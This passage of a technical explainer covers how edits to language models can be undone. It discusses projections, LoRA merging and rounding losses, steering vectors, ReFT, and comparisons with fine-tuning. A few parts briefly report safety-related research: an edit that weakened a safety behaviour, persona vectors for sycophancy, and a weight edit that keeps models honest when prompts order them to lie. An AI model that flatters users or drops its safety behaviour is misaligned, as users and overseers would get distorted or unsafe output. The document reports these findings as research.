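The row $d^\top W$ is $(0.6 + 2.4,\ 1.2 + 3.2) = (3, 4.4)$. Multiplying it by $d$ and subtracting gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 2.64 \\ 2.4 & 3.52 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & -0.64 \\ 0.6 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

$W$ can't be recovered from $W'$ alone, because other matrices have the same projection. The matrix with rows $(-0.2, -0.04)$ and $(1.4, 1.28)$ is one example, and adding $d$ times any row to $W'$ gives another. Someone who has only $W'$ can work out $d$, up to its sign, because it is the one direction in which $W'$ never writes, but they can't work out the row $(3, 4.4)$ that they would also need to restore $W$.

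With $d$ and $d^\top W$ on file, the undo is one line:

$$W = W' + d\,(d^\top W)$$

Undoing the edit requires little storage. The second MLP matrix in Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 by 14,336, or 58.7 million numbers. To restore it, the firm needs to keep only the direction (4,096 numbers) and the row (14,336 numbers), a total of 18,432. If it edits every writing matrix in that model with the same direction, it needs to keep about 722,000 numbers to restore 2.9 billion.

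Rounding is the remaining difficulty. Many models use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In BF16, the entry −0.64 becomes −0.640625. Adding back 2.64 gives 1.999375, which rounds to 2 in BF16, the original value. The other three entries are also restored exactly.

The original weights come back because BF16 numbers are evenly spaced between consecutive powers of two. If the spacing around the edited weight is no wider than around the original, the rounding error is at most half a step, and the final rounding usually removes it. This assumes that the firm keeps $d$ and $d^\top W$ at higher precision and rounds only at the end.

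The exceptions are mostly weights that the edit made larger. If the edit turns 0.01 into 1.01, BF16 stores 1.0078, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.0078 instead of 0.01. Before deleting the old file, the firm can run the undo once, compare the result with the original, and save the correct values of any weights that differ.

### Checkpoints, differences and adapters

The firm could avoid all this by keeping the old checkpoint. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes, which is manageable for one model, but twenty variants take about 320 gigabytes. The firm could instead store the difference between the old and new weights. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) uses "update" for both such a difference and a LoRA adapter, since either one turns the base model into the changed one. After full fine-tuning, the difference is as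 big as the model, but after a projection it can be stored as just $d$ and $d^\top W$.

For one 4,096 × 14,336 matrix, the options compare as follows.

| What the firm keeps | Numbers to store | How it undoes the change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old matrix | 58.7 million | Load it | Exact |
| The full difference | 58.7 million | Subtract it | Up to rounding |
| $d$ and $d^\top W$, after a projection | 18,432 | Add $d(d^\top W)$ | Up to rounding |
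| A rank-8 LoRA adapter, unmerged | 147,456 | Stop loading it | Exact |
| A rank-8 LoRA adapter, merged | 147,456 | Subtract it from the merged matrix | Up to rounding |
| Only the merged matrix | 0 | Impossible | None |

To merge an adapter, the operator multiplies the product $BA$ by a scale factor $s$ and adds the result to the original weights. The scale factor is usually a setting called $\alpha$ divided by the rank. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) notes that this scaled product is exactly the difference between the fine-tuned and the original weights. To unmerge the adapter, the operator subtracts the same scaled product.

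Merging can lose most of the adapter. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) measured this on Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion weights. A typical entry of the update was only 1.5 per cent of one BF16 rounding step, so most merged weights rounded back to their old values. Only 2.6 per cent of the entries changed by at least half a step. Merging in BF16 kept 34 per cent of the update, measured by its norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). Merging into NVIDIA's compressed release of the same model, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, kept 7 per cent, and the adapted 4-bit weights didn't change at all.

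The part of the update that survived in BF16 also pointed in a very different direction from the trained update, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.26 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). An ordinary adapter that Sandha and colleagues trained on the same data lost most of its benchmark gain after merging. They got around the problem by rounding the merged weights at every training step, so that training optimised the part of the update that survives.

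Other groups have run into the same problem:

- *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) found that 18 per cent of an adapter's effect on the logits survived merging into 4-bit weights. Its system therefore keeps the adapter as a separate 42-megabyte file beside a read-only base.
- In *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), two merged 4-bit models scored 75.6 and 74.4 per cent, against 74.0 and 73.9 for the base without an adapter. That is what one would expect if merging had simply returned the base.
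- *Sol-H3* (2026) reports a 35 per cent error in a video model's output after merging into BF16, and 6 per cent when the merged weights stayed in 32 bits. The test used a single input.

Small losses in the weights can still change answers. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) set a rule in advance that a merged model would be trusted only if its answers agreed with the unmerged model's on at least 99 per cent of 3,406 test prompts and three headline rates differed by no more than 0.02. Only 3 of 51 checkpoints passed. Agreement ranged from 92.4 to 99.1 per cent, so most of the failures were small, but anyone who tests an unmerged adapter and then ships the merged model is shipping a slightly different model from the one they tested.

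None of these studies measured unmerging, but the arithmetic suggests that it should restore the base weights more accurately than merging adds the adapter. Near a base weight of 1.5, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the update is 0.001, the merged weight rounds to 1.5 and the update is lost, but subtracting 0.001 gives 1.499, which also rounds to 1.5. If the update is 0.005, the merged weight rounds to 1.5078, and subtracting 0.005 gives 1.5028, which rounds back to 1.5. As with the projection, some weights near a power of two will be off by a step, and these errors could build up if an operator merges and unmerges repeatedly. It's safer to start from a clean copy of the base each time. Compressed formats are riskier because groups of weights share a scale, and the software may choose a new one when it compresses them again.

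A projection is much less likely to be lost to rounding because it changes the weights more. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, an average direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the sum of squared weights, so removing it changes the matrix by 1/64 of its norm, or about 1.6 per cent. By comparison, the update in Nemotron-3.5 was about 0.009 per cent of the norm of the weights it changed.

### Edits that keep the old component

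The firm needs to store $d^\top W$ only to undo a full projection. Partial projections and reflections are invertible on weights, as they are on activations, so the firm can undo them using only $d$ and the strength.

*Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides examples of both. The researchers worked on two small vision-language models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, which often got stuck repeating themselves until they hit the token limit. They gave the weights and a description of the failure to GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model acting as an agent. It could run code on the weights and request up to 40 test runs, but it couldn't train the models.

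The edit chosen for the 0.8B model was a half-strength projection, $W' = W - 0.5\,u(u^\top W)$, applied to 15 attention output matrices, with one direction $u$ per matrix. The share of answers that ended in a loop fell from 26.1 to 4.3 per cent, and average accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 48.2 to 51.9 per cent. Each edited matrix keeps half of the original's component along $u$, so adding $u(u^\top W')$ restores the original matrix, up to rounding.

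For the 2B model, part of the edit was a reflection. In four attention heads, the agent replaced the head's block of the output matrix, $W_h$, with

$$W_h' = W_h - 2\,(W_h d_h)\,d_h^\top = W_h\,(I - 2\,d_h d_h^\top)$$

Here $d_h$ multiplies $W_h$ from the right, because it is a direction in the head's output before the output matrix maps that output into the stream. As with reflecting an activation, applying the edit twice restores the original matrix. With the small matrix and direction from before, $W_h d_h = (2.2, 5)$, and the reflected matrix has rows $(-1.64, -1.52)$ and $(-3, -4)$. A second reflection restores the original rows, $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$.

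Reflection also seems to have worked better here than projection. On the agent's practice questions, the share of answers that ended in a loop fell from 25.0 per cent at strength 0 to 13.3 per cent at strength 1 (a full projection) and 7.1 per cent at strength 2 (the reflection). The agent reported these figures itself, but Fan and colleagues confirmed on separate questions that the four-head edit reduced the share of answers cut off at the token limit. The final 2B edit also multiplied the weights for one other head by 1.5, which the operator can undo by dividing them by 1.5.

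### Reversing an edit without the original

Someone who downloads an edited model may have neither the original weights nor the direction used in the edit. For one family of edits, researchers have found a way to recover much of the old behaviour without either.

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a model, such as a country's capital, by computing an update to one or more MLP matrices. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reverses such edits using only the edited weights. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces (each a column multiplied by a row), ordered by size. The edit is mainly in the largest pieces, so dropping them removes most of it and moves the model's outputs back towards the original ones.

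This removes every edit in the matrix, including any the owner wants to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore shrink only some of the numbers within the largest pieces. They train the amount of shrinkage on prompts about the facts whose edits they want to reverse. In their main test, they made 100 edits to a model and tried to reverse 50 of them.

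The results depend heavily on the model and the editing method. For GPT-2-XL, edited in one layer with a method called ROME, the next token matched the original model's on 21 per cent of the selected facts before reversal and on 96 per cent after it. On the other 50 facts, 74 per cent of predictions still matched the edited model. LLaMA3-8B, edited in several layers with a method called MEMIT, did much worse: 59 per cent of the selected facts went back to the original prediction, and only 55 per cent of the others kept their edit. (Both tests used the same set of facts, CounterFact.)

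Both methods restore the original outputs approximately, but neither restores the original weights. They also rely on the edit having added something large to the matrix, which they can find and shrink. A projection instead removes $d^\top W$, and dropping the largest components of $W'$ can't restore it because $W'$ doesn't contain it. To get its long answers back, the firm would still need its 18,432 numbers per matrix or the old checkpoint.

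### When fine-tuning follows the edit

If the firm edits its model to give short answers and later fine-tunes it on new product information, the answers may not stay short. Glass and colleagues used five models with 3 to 14 billion weights to test whether such an edit survives later fine-tuning.

Their brevity edit strengthens a direction instead of removing one:

$$W' = W + a\,d\,(d^\top W)$$

The direction $d$ comes from comparing activations on prompts that call for long answers, with and without an added instruction to be brief. Setting $a = 1$ in every layer had produced degenerate text, so the strength $a$ for each layer comes from a search for values that shorten answers with little change to the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. The edit multiplies the component along $d$ by $1 + a$, so anyone who knows $d$ and $a$ can undo it by dividing that component by $1 + a$.

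They then trained all the weights of each edited model in two separate ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 262,144 example answers. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), it wrote its own answers and learned from a second model's scores of them. The table shows the average length, in tokens, of answers to 300 prompts.

| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then RLHF |
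|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Every test prompt asked for a very brief summary, and the edit made answers shorter than that request alone did. The firm would want to know how long the edited model's answers are without the request, but the experiment didn't test this.

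After RLHF, the edit's effect was still present in all five models. RLHF without the edit gave a mean of 95.9 tokens, so most of the brevity came from the edit. After supervised fine-tuning the mean was 68.6 tokens, but the results varied by model. The three Llama models stayed as brief as before or became briefer, SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original length, and Qwen3-14B lost about 70 per cent of the effect. Qwen's answers were so short to begin with that this loss was only ten tokens.

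Glass and colleagues didn't measure the length of unedited models' answers after supervised fine-tuning. So it's hard to say whether training counteracted the edit in SOLAR or would have made that model's answers longer anyway. The extra brevity in two of the Llama models may likewise come from the training data.

A natural guess is that training simply reversed the edit in SOLAR. To check, Glass and colleagues computed a recovery ratio for the edited matrices:

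$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{tuned}} \rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}} \rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{original}} \rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}} \rVert}$$

The norm $\lVert d^\top W \rVert$ measures how strongly the matrix writes along $d$. $\rho$ is 0 if fine-tuning leaves this norm at its edited value and 1 if fine-tuning returns it to its original value. For the small matrix above, the norm is 5.325, and an edit with $a = 0.5$ raises it to 7.988. If fine-tuning then lowers it to 7.985, $\rho$ is about 0.001.

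That is also about the highest value in the ten brevity runs. The mean was 0.04 per cent of the edit after supervised fine-tuning and 0.01 per cent after RLHF. The average over all 20 runs in the paper was 0.4 per cent. The other ten runs used an edit that weakened a safety behaviour. Much of that behaviour came back after supervised fine-tuning, though the edit again remained almost intact.

The ratio can miss even a complete change in $d^\top W$ if the norm stays the same, so Glass and colleagues also measured, entry by entry, how much of the edit the training update cancelled. For the brevity edit, the update cancelled about 0.04 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 0.01 per cent after RLHF. Training changed the weights along $d$ more than along random directions, but hardly any of that change moved them back towards their original values.

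SOLAR's long answers returned even though the edit remained in the weights. Glass and colleagues suggest that the model developed another way to produce the old behaviour, but they didn't identify one. They measured only the attention output matrices and the second MLP matrices. Fine-tuning also changed the matrices that read from the residual stream, and these may have stopped responding to $d$.

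This complicates undoing the edit. If the firm divides the edit out of a fine-tuned model, it gets a new model, with the original strength along $d$ and all the changes that training made while the edit was in place. In SOLAR's case, the answers might come out longer than they were originally. To get the model it would have had without the edit, the firm has to go back to the original weights and repeat the fine-tuning. To know whether the answers are still short, it has to measure their length again, because the edit's presence in the file doesn't show that they are.

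## Choosing between an activation intervention and fine-tuning

The firm can undo either an activation intervention or fine-tuning if it keeps the right files, so it can't choose between them on reversibility alone. It also needs to know how well each method works, on which questions, and how much it costs to build and run.

### Eight criteria

Ostermann and colleagues use results from earlier papers to rate methods for adapting a model on eight criteria. In their table, "good" means that papers commonly demonstrate the property, "poor" means that papers regularly report a limitation, and "mixed" means that the evidence conflicts, is thin or depends on the task.

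| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA adapter | Vector from average differences | Trained activation intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: steady behaviour on inputs of the intended kind | Mixed | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Generalisation: works in settings absent from the training data | Mixed | Good | Good | Mixed | Good |
| Specificity: leaves other behaviour alone | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Good | Good |
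| Data efficiency | Good | Poor | Mixed | Good | Mixed |
| Compute efficiency, in training and in use | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Composability: combines with other changes | Good | Poor | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
| Usability | Good | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |
| Reversibility | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Good |

Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive", and some of them are generous. They rate the reliability of steering vectors "good" based on tests with prompts like the ones that produced the vector. Two pairs of prompts can be enough to compute a vector, but results vary a lot with fewer than about 80 to 100 pairs. They also rate LoRA's composability "good", even though they write in the main text that combining several adapters cleanly remains difficult.

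The last row, on reversibility, is the least useful. Ostermann and colleagues define reversibility as the extent to which someone can undo or adjust a change without lasting side effects on the model. They write that researchers rarely evaluate it directly because "its assessment is often trivial", but assessing it by their definition takes some checking. The "good" for LoRA holds only if the operator still has the adapter in its own file, and the "poor" for full fine-tuning holds only if the old checkpoint is gone.

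The row also doesn't show that the firm can switch a hook or an unmerged adapter for each request, while replacing a 16-gigabyte checkpoint takes longer and affects every customer on that copy of the model. Adjustable strength is not much of a reason to choose one method over the other, since an operator can multiply a LoRA update by 0.5 as easily as a steering vector.

Papers disagree about how much overhead steering adds to serving because they consider different kinds of overhead. Ostermann and colleagues report that adding a vector creates almost none, while *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts the overhead of steering during inference as a serious drawback. A model with 8 billion weights does roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and adding a vector at one layer takes about 4,000 more. But fast serving programs plan a fixed sequence of operations in advance,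 and a hook interrupts it. Sun and colleagues accept that more engineering could solve this.

A model with a merged adapter or fine-tuned weights runs as fast as the original and needs no special code, but each copy has only one style. If some customers want short answers and others want long ones, the firm has to run two copies, or one copy with a hook or adapter that it can turn on and off.

### A constant shift and a shift that depends on the input

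Fine-tuning also acts by shifting activations. If training changes a matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, the layer's output for an input $z$ moves from $Wz$ to $Wz + \Delta W z$. Xu and colleagues write the main methods in this form, with $m$ as the strength:

| Change | Shift in the layer's output |
|---|---|
| Weights and bias | $m\,(\Delta W z + \Delta b)$ |
| LoRA | $m\,BAz$ |
| Steering vector | $m\,v$ |

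A steering vector shifts the output by the same amount for every input $z$, while the shift from a weight change depends on $z$. The simplest weight change, $\Delta W = u k^\top$, shifts the output by $u\,(k \cdot z)$. If $k = (1, 0)$, the input $(3, 1)$ gives a shift of $3u$ and the input $(0, 2)$ gives none. A steering vector of $3u$ would shift both by $3u$. So the firm's vector applies the same shift to "When do you open?", which already gets a one-line answer, as to a request to explain a bill. Training could find a $k$ that produces a shift only for requests like the second.

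A projection is somewhere between the two. It shifts an activation $h$ by $-d\,(d \cdot h)$, so the direction is fixed but the size depends on the activation.

How much of fine-tuning could a change to activations reproduce? Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work this out for the gated MLP that most current models use:

$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\,q, \qquad q = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

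Here $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For a small change $\Delta h$ to the input, the change in the output depends on $W_g \Delta h$ and $W_u \Delta h$. For a small change to the weights, the same formula applies with $(\Delta W_g)h$ and $(\Delta W_u)h$ in their places and $(\Delta W_d)\,q$ added.

Because of the extra term, Adila and colleagues move the intervention from before the MLP to after it. An intervention there still doesn't capture fine-tuning's changes to attention. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 per cent as large as the whole layer's. They therefore intervene at the end of the layer, after attention and the MLP have both added their outputs to the residual stream.

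Despite the similar formulas, adding $\Delta h$ before the MLP can only approximate the effect of most weight changes. To match one exactly, a single $\Delta h$ would have to satisfy both $W_g \Delta h = (\Delta W_g)h$ and $W_u \Delta h = (\Delta W_u)h$. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is 28,672 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which usually have no exact solution even without the extra term. At the end of the layer, adding the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's always reproduces the effect exactly. The practical problem is to compute or approximate that difference without running the fine-tuned model.

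There are also changes that neither method can make alone. Suppose a layer outputs $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where the first $x$ is the part that bypasses the MLP and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. We want the layer to output $\tfrac12 x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ instead, which is −1 for $x = -2$ and 3 for $x = 2$.

- Fine-tuning the MLP's output gives $x + a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is −2 at $x = -2$ for every $a$.
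- Scaling the layer's final activation gives $b\,(x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, which needs $b = \tfrac12$ for $x = -2$ and $b = \tfrac34$ for $x = 2$.
- Doubling the MLP's output and then halving the total gives the right answer for both.

In a real model, the two parts often point in different directions, so an intervention can partly separate them. Adila and colleagues note that doing so may require very large coefficients.

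### Training an intervention while the weights stay frozen

An intervention on activations doesn't have to be a fixed vector. In 2024 Wu, Arora and colleagues, in *ReFT*, trained small functions that change activations while the model's own weights stay as they are. The name stands for "representation finetuning". Their main version, LoReFT, computes

$$h' = h + R^\top (Ah + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ are a few unit vectors at right angles to one another. $Rh$ gives the activation's current component along each of them, and $Ah + b$ gives the learned values that replace those components. If $A$ and $b$ are zero, the intervention is the full projection described earlier. With the single direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3, 4, 12)$, the current component is 5. If the learned value is 2, the new activation is $(1.2, 1.6, 12)$.

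LoReFT acts only on a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the computation it adds doesn't grow with the prompt's length. On eight tests of common-sense reasoning with LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2 per cent, against 74.7 for LoRA. The number of parameters it trained was 0.031 per cent of the number of weights in the model, compared with 0.826 per cent for LoRA. Wu and colleagues took the LoRA scores from another group's paper instead of rerunning the method.

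Adila and colleagues got much worse results from ReFT. They compared it with their own intervention, which adds $W_2\phi(W_1 h)$ to the residual stream at the end of every layer. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are thin trained matrices, and in this test $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on six reasoning tasks, in percentage points above or below full fine-tuning.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-4B |
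|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| End-of-layer intervention, rank 8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| End-of-layer intervention, rank 1 | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| Fixed trained vector at the end of each layer | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |
| ReFT, rank 8, every layer | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |

The rank-8 intervention stays within a point of full fine-tuning while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters. LoRA was 1.7 points ahead of it on Qwen3-4B, although Adila and colleagues say the intervention consistently beats LoRA.

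The best test of whether an intervention benefits from depending on the input is to compare the fixed vector with the rank-1 intervention, since they are similar in size. Input dependence helped on Gemma, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, it narrowed the gap to full fine-tuning from 1.7 points to 0.9. It made almost no difference on the smallest Llama. These results are decent support for the theory, though the rank-1 intervention trains about twice as many parameters.

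ReFT's poor showing may partly reflect the set-up. Wu and colleagues choose the layers and token positions for each use, while Adila and colleagues applied ReFT at every layer to match their own method. In a separate test on following instructions, however, the every-layer version did better than the published four-layer one, with win rates against a reference model of 10.96 and 9.50 per cent. (Full fine-tuning reached 11.49 and the best end-of-layer intervention 11.34. With standard errors of about 0.5, that test can't rank the top few methods.)

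Adila and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter and an activation intervention together. At first the two learned nearly the same thing, so the researchers used the projection $I - VV^\top$ to confine the intervention to directions orthogonal to the adapter's output. In theory the two together can express more, but the gain was inconsistent. With this constraint, the combination scored highest in three of nine pairings of model and task and tied for first in two more.

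A trained intervention is still an activation intervention. The firm would keep it in a small file, load it alongside the original weights, and stop loading it to get the long answers back. The firm would first need training data and a training run, so the intervention is rated below a plain steering vector on both data and compute in the criteria table.

### Direct comparisons

Researchers had long compared steering methods mostly with one another. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also compared them with prompting and fine-tuning, using two sizes of Gemma 2 and sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They prepared 144 examples for each concept, half with answers that include the concept and half with ordinary answers. A language model then scored the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

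The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a low score on any one of them pulls it down. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. A method therefore can't get a high overall score just by mentioning the target concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in every sentence.

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the activation methods, only a newly trained one, ReFT-r1, came close to them. Using the difference between average activations worked less well, and sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many separate features, did worse still. The test may favour prompting, since it is easy to ask a model to mention a bridge but harder to put some other behaviours into words.

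Later work has changed part of this ranking. Ostermann and colleagues cite a 2025 study that improved steering with sparse autoencoders by selecting better features. Xu and colleagues trained vectors, LoRA adapters and one set of MLP weights with the same objectives and compared them on ten AxBench concepts. Each cell gives the overall score for Gemma-2-9B, then for Qwen-2.5-7B. The unmodified models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

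| What they changed | Difference of averages, no training | Ordinary fine-tuning objective | Xu and colleagues' objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 1.06 / 1.00 | 1.45 / 1.58 | 1.65 / 1.65 |
| LoRA adapter | Not applicable | 1.52 / 1.32 | 1.64 / 1.64 |
| MLP weights in one layer | Not applicable | 1.45 / 1.13 | 1.62 / 1.43 |

The method used to obtain the vector mattered more than whether the change was to activations or weights. A trained vector did about as well as LoRA, even though it applies the same shift to every input. A constant shift may be enough for bringing a concept into an answer. The comparison left out prompting, so it doesn't show whether trained vectors now outperform prompting.

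Xu and colleagues designed their objective around two quantities. Take a question with a short answer and a long one, to which the model gives probabilities $P_s$ and $P_l$. Preference is $\log(P_s/P_l)$. Utility is the log-odds of giving either of the two, both of which are sensible answers:

$$\log\frac{P_s + P_l}{1 - P_s - P_l}$$

Suppose the short answer and its alternative have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 before steering, and 0.2 and 0.02 after it. Preference for the short answer rises from 1.10 to 2.30, but utility falls from −0.41 to −1.27 because the model now gives more probability to other outputs. The training objective rewards the model for keeping a wide enough gap between the two answers and keeping both likely.

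Vectors, adapters and weight changes all produced similar curves as their strength increased. Preference rose steadily at first and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. So the damage from too much strength isn't unique to steering. Xu and colleagues attribute it to activations leaving the region that the later layers learned to handle. Their formula fits the curves well, mostly with $R^2$ above 0.95, but it has enough adjustable parameters to fit many smooth curves, so the good fit is only weak evidence for their explanation.

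### Weight edits against steering

Some researchers find a steering direction without training, which takes little compute, and then store the result in the weights. They want better control as well as easier serving.

Steer2Edit starts with a steering vector for each attention or MLP part and decides how much to change each attention head and each MLP neuron. It first measures the cosine $g$ between the vector and the component's average output. Components with a small $g$ stay as they are, and the rest get a change of size

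$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho\,(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\rho$ and $\alpha$ are settings that control how strong and how selective the edit is. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, a component with $g = 0.5$ gets a change of 1, one with $g = -0.35$ gets −0.5 and one with $g = 0.1$ gets none.

The change then strengthens or weakens the component's existing output along the vector. It has the same form as Glass and colleagues' brevity edit, except that the strength varies by component. Someone who has recorded the directions and strengths can undo it in the same way, unless the edit completely removes a component's output along the vector.

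At equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by 17.2 per cent on safety, 9.8 per cent on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent on shortening the model's reasoning. The reasoning result is the closest to the firm's problem. Two of the steering methods acted at a single layer and barely shortened the reasoning. The edit that shortened it spread small changes over MLP neurons in many layers, whereas the edits for safety and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads. Sun and colleagues also ran a steering method at every layer, which did shorten reasoning, though less efficiently. So part of the advantage may come from acting in the right places rather than from changing weights.

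The same doubt applies to *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, in which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted models to stay truthful when a prompt orders them to lie. They asked a model 25 questions, both with orders to answer falsely and with orders to answer truthfully, then looked for inputs to each weight matrix that were much more active under the orders to lie. They scored each weight by its size and by this difference in activity, and rescaled the top 4 per cent of weights in each matrix.

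On two benchmarks and five models, the edit gave more honest answers than steering, an honesty prompt or an older editing method. It beat the best of these by 0.5 to 10 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant on three of the five models.

A second experiment is more useful for choosing a method. The researchers put general-knowledge facts into seven prompt formats, built an edit or a steering vector from one format, and tested it on the others. The table shows the percentage of honest answers.

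| Model | Other single-turn formats: edit | Steering | Unedited | Multi-turn: edit | Steering | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 94.6 | 90.5 | 72.9 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 63.5 | 33.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9 | 93.7 | 70.3 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 60.7 |
| Falcon3-3B | 93.6 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Mean | 95.8 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 73.6 | 69.5 | 52.1 |

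The edit transferred better to new single-turn formats on every model, though excluding Llama reduces the average gap from 12.4 points to 5.3. In multi-turn conversations, the edit made Phi and Falcon less honest.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues point out that the steering was applied at one layer and the edit at many, so this experiment can't show that weights are a better place to intervene than activations. In another test, they steered several layers, and steering still trailed the edit by 4.2 and 5.3 points on the two benchmarks. The number of layers is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference. They didn't compare the edit with fine-tuning.

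The edit also made four models 8 to 29 points less willing to write false statements for legitimate purposes such as fiction. A hook would let an operator switch the intervention off for a request to write a story.

### Methods that use activations but change the weights

Methods built on directions in activation space are not always removable. Circuit breakers, a 2024 training method, change the model's weights. Wu and colleagues put them in the same class as ReFT and steering vectors, which makes sense if the class is methods that work on representations.

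The confusion covers two different uses of activations during training. Some methods put them in the training objective. LoRRA, the adapter method from Zou and colleagues' *Representation Engineering*, sets its target by adding a chosen direction to the original model's activations:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert h_{\text{adapted}} - (h_{\text{original}} + \alpha v) \rVert$$

The adapter now produces the shift, so $v$ doesn't need to be added when the model runs. Circuit breakers train an adapter similarly, with an objective that pushes activations away from the original model's on harmful content and keeps them close to the original's on ordinary text.

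Other methods change activations during fine-tuning but not when the model is later used. In Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, researchers computed directions for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. They used these directions for ordinary steering. Surprisingly, they also added the sycophancy direction during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise have made the model more sycophantic.

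A simplified case shows why this can help. Suppose the model's activations start with a component of 1 along the sycophancy direction, and fitting the training data requires a component of 5. Ordinary training would change the weights until the component reached 5. If a hook adds 4 during training, the model already fits the data, so training changes the weights little. When the operator then detaches the hook, the component returns to 1. Reattaching the hook would make the finished model sycophantic.

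Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, uses a projection instead. A hook removes the directions for an unwanted concept throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the data without using them. The hook is removed after training.

| Method | When it changes activations directly | What the operator runs afterwards | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector or projection | During use | Original weights and a hook | Detach the hook |
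| ReFT | During training and use | Original weights and a small trained file | Stop loading the file |
| LoRRA, circuit breakers | Never; the objective refers to them | Original weights with an adapter, or merged weights | Drop the adapter, or load the old checkpoint |
| Steering during fine-tuning, concept ablation fine-tuning | During training only | Fine-tuned weights | Load the old checkpoint, or drop an unmerged adapter |

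The methods in the last two rows leave no hook to remove. A method's name doesn't reliably show whether it changes the weights, since ReFT has "finetuning" in its name but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The firm should therefore ask which files differ from the original and what code runs alongside them.

### Three worked choices

Suppose a firm wants short answers for customers on phones but expects to change its mind. It should try a prompt first, because that takes almost no work and prompting ranked first in AxBench. If the model keeps drifting back to long answers, or small changes in the prompt's wording make a big difference, the firm can compute a steering vector from about a hundred pairs of short and long answers. If its serving program supports adapters but makes hooks awkward to use, an unmerged LoRA adapter is just as easy to turn off. Ostermann and colleagues also favour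 steering for changes that are temporary or depend on the context, and weight changes for ones that should persist everywhere. Merging the adapter starts to make sense once every customer wants short answers and the firm has stopped adjusting them.

If the firm wants to teach its model a new skill, such as working out delivery charges from a table with many nested rules, adding a fixed vector to the activations is unlikely to be enough. The closest evidence comes from ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists of numbers. On Qwen3-4B, a fixed vector in every layer scored 11.8 points below full fine-tuning, the rank-1 intervention 13.5 below, and the rank-8 intervention 3.1 below, while LoRA scored 0.9 above. LoRA is the sensible starting point, stored in a separate file so that the firm can remove it. If LoRA falls short, the next option is full fine-tuning, with the old checkpoint saved.

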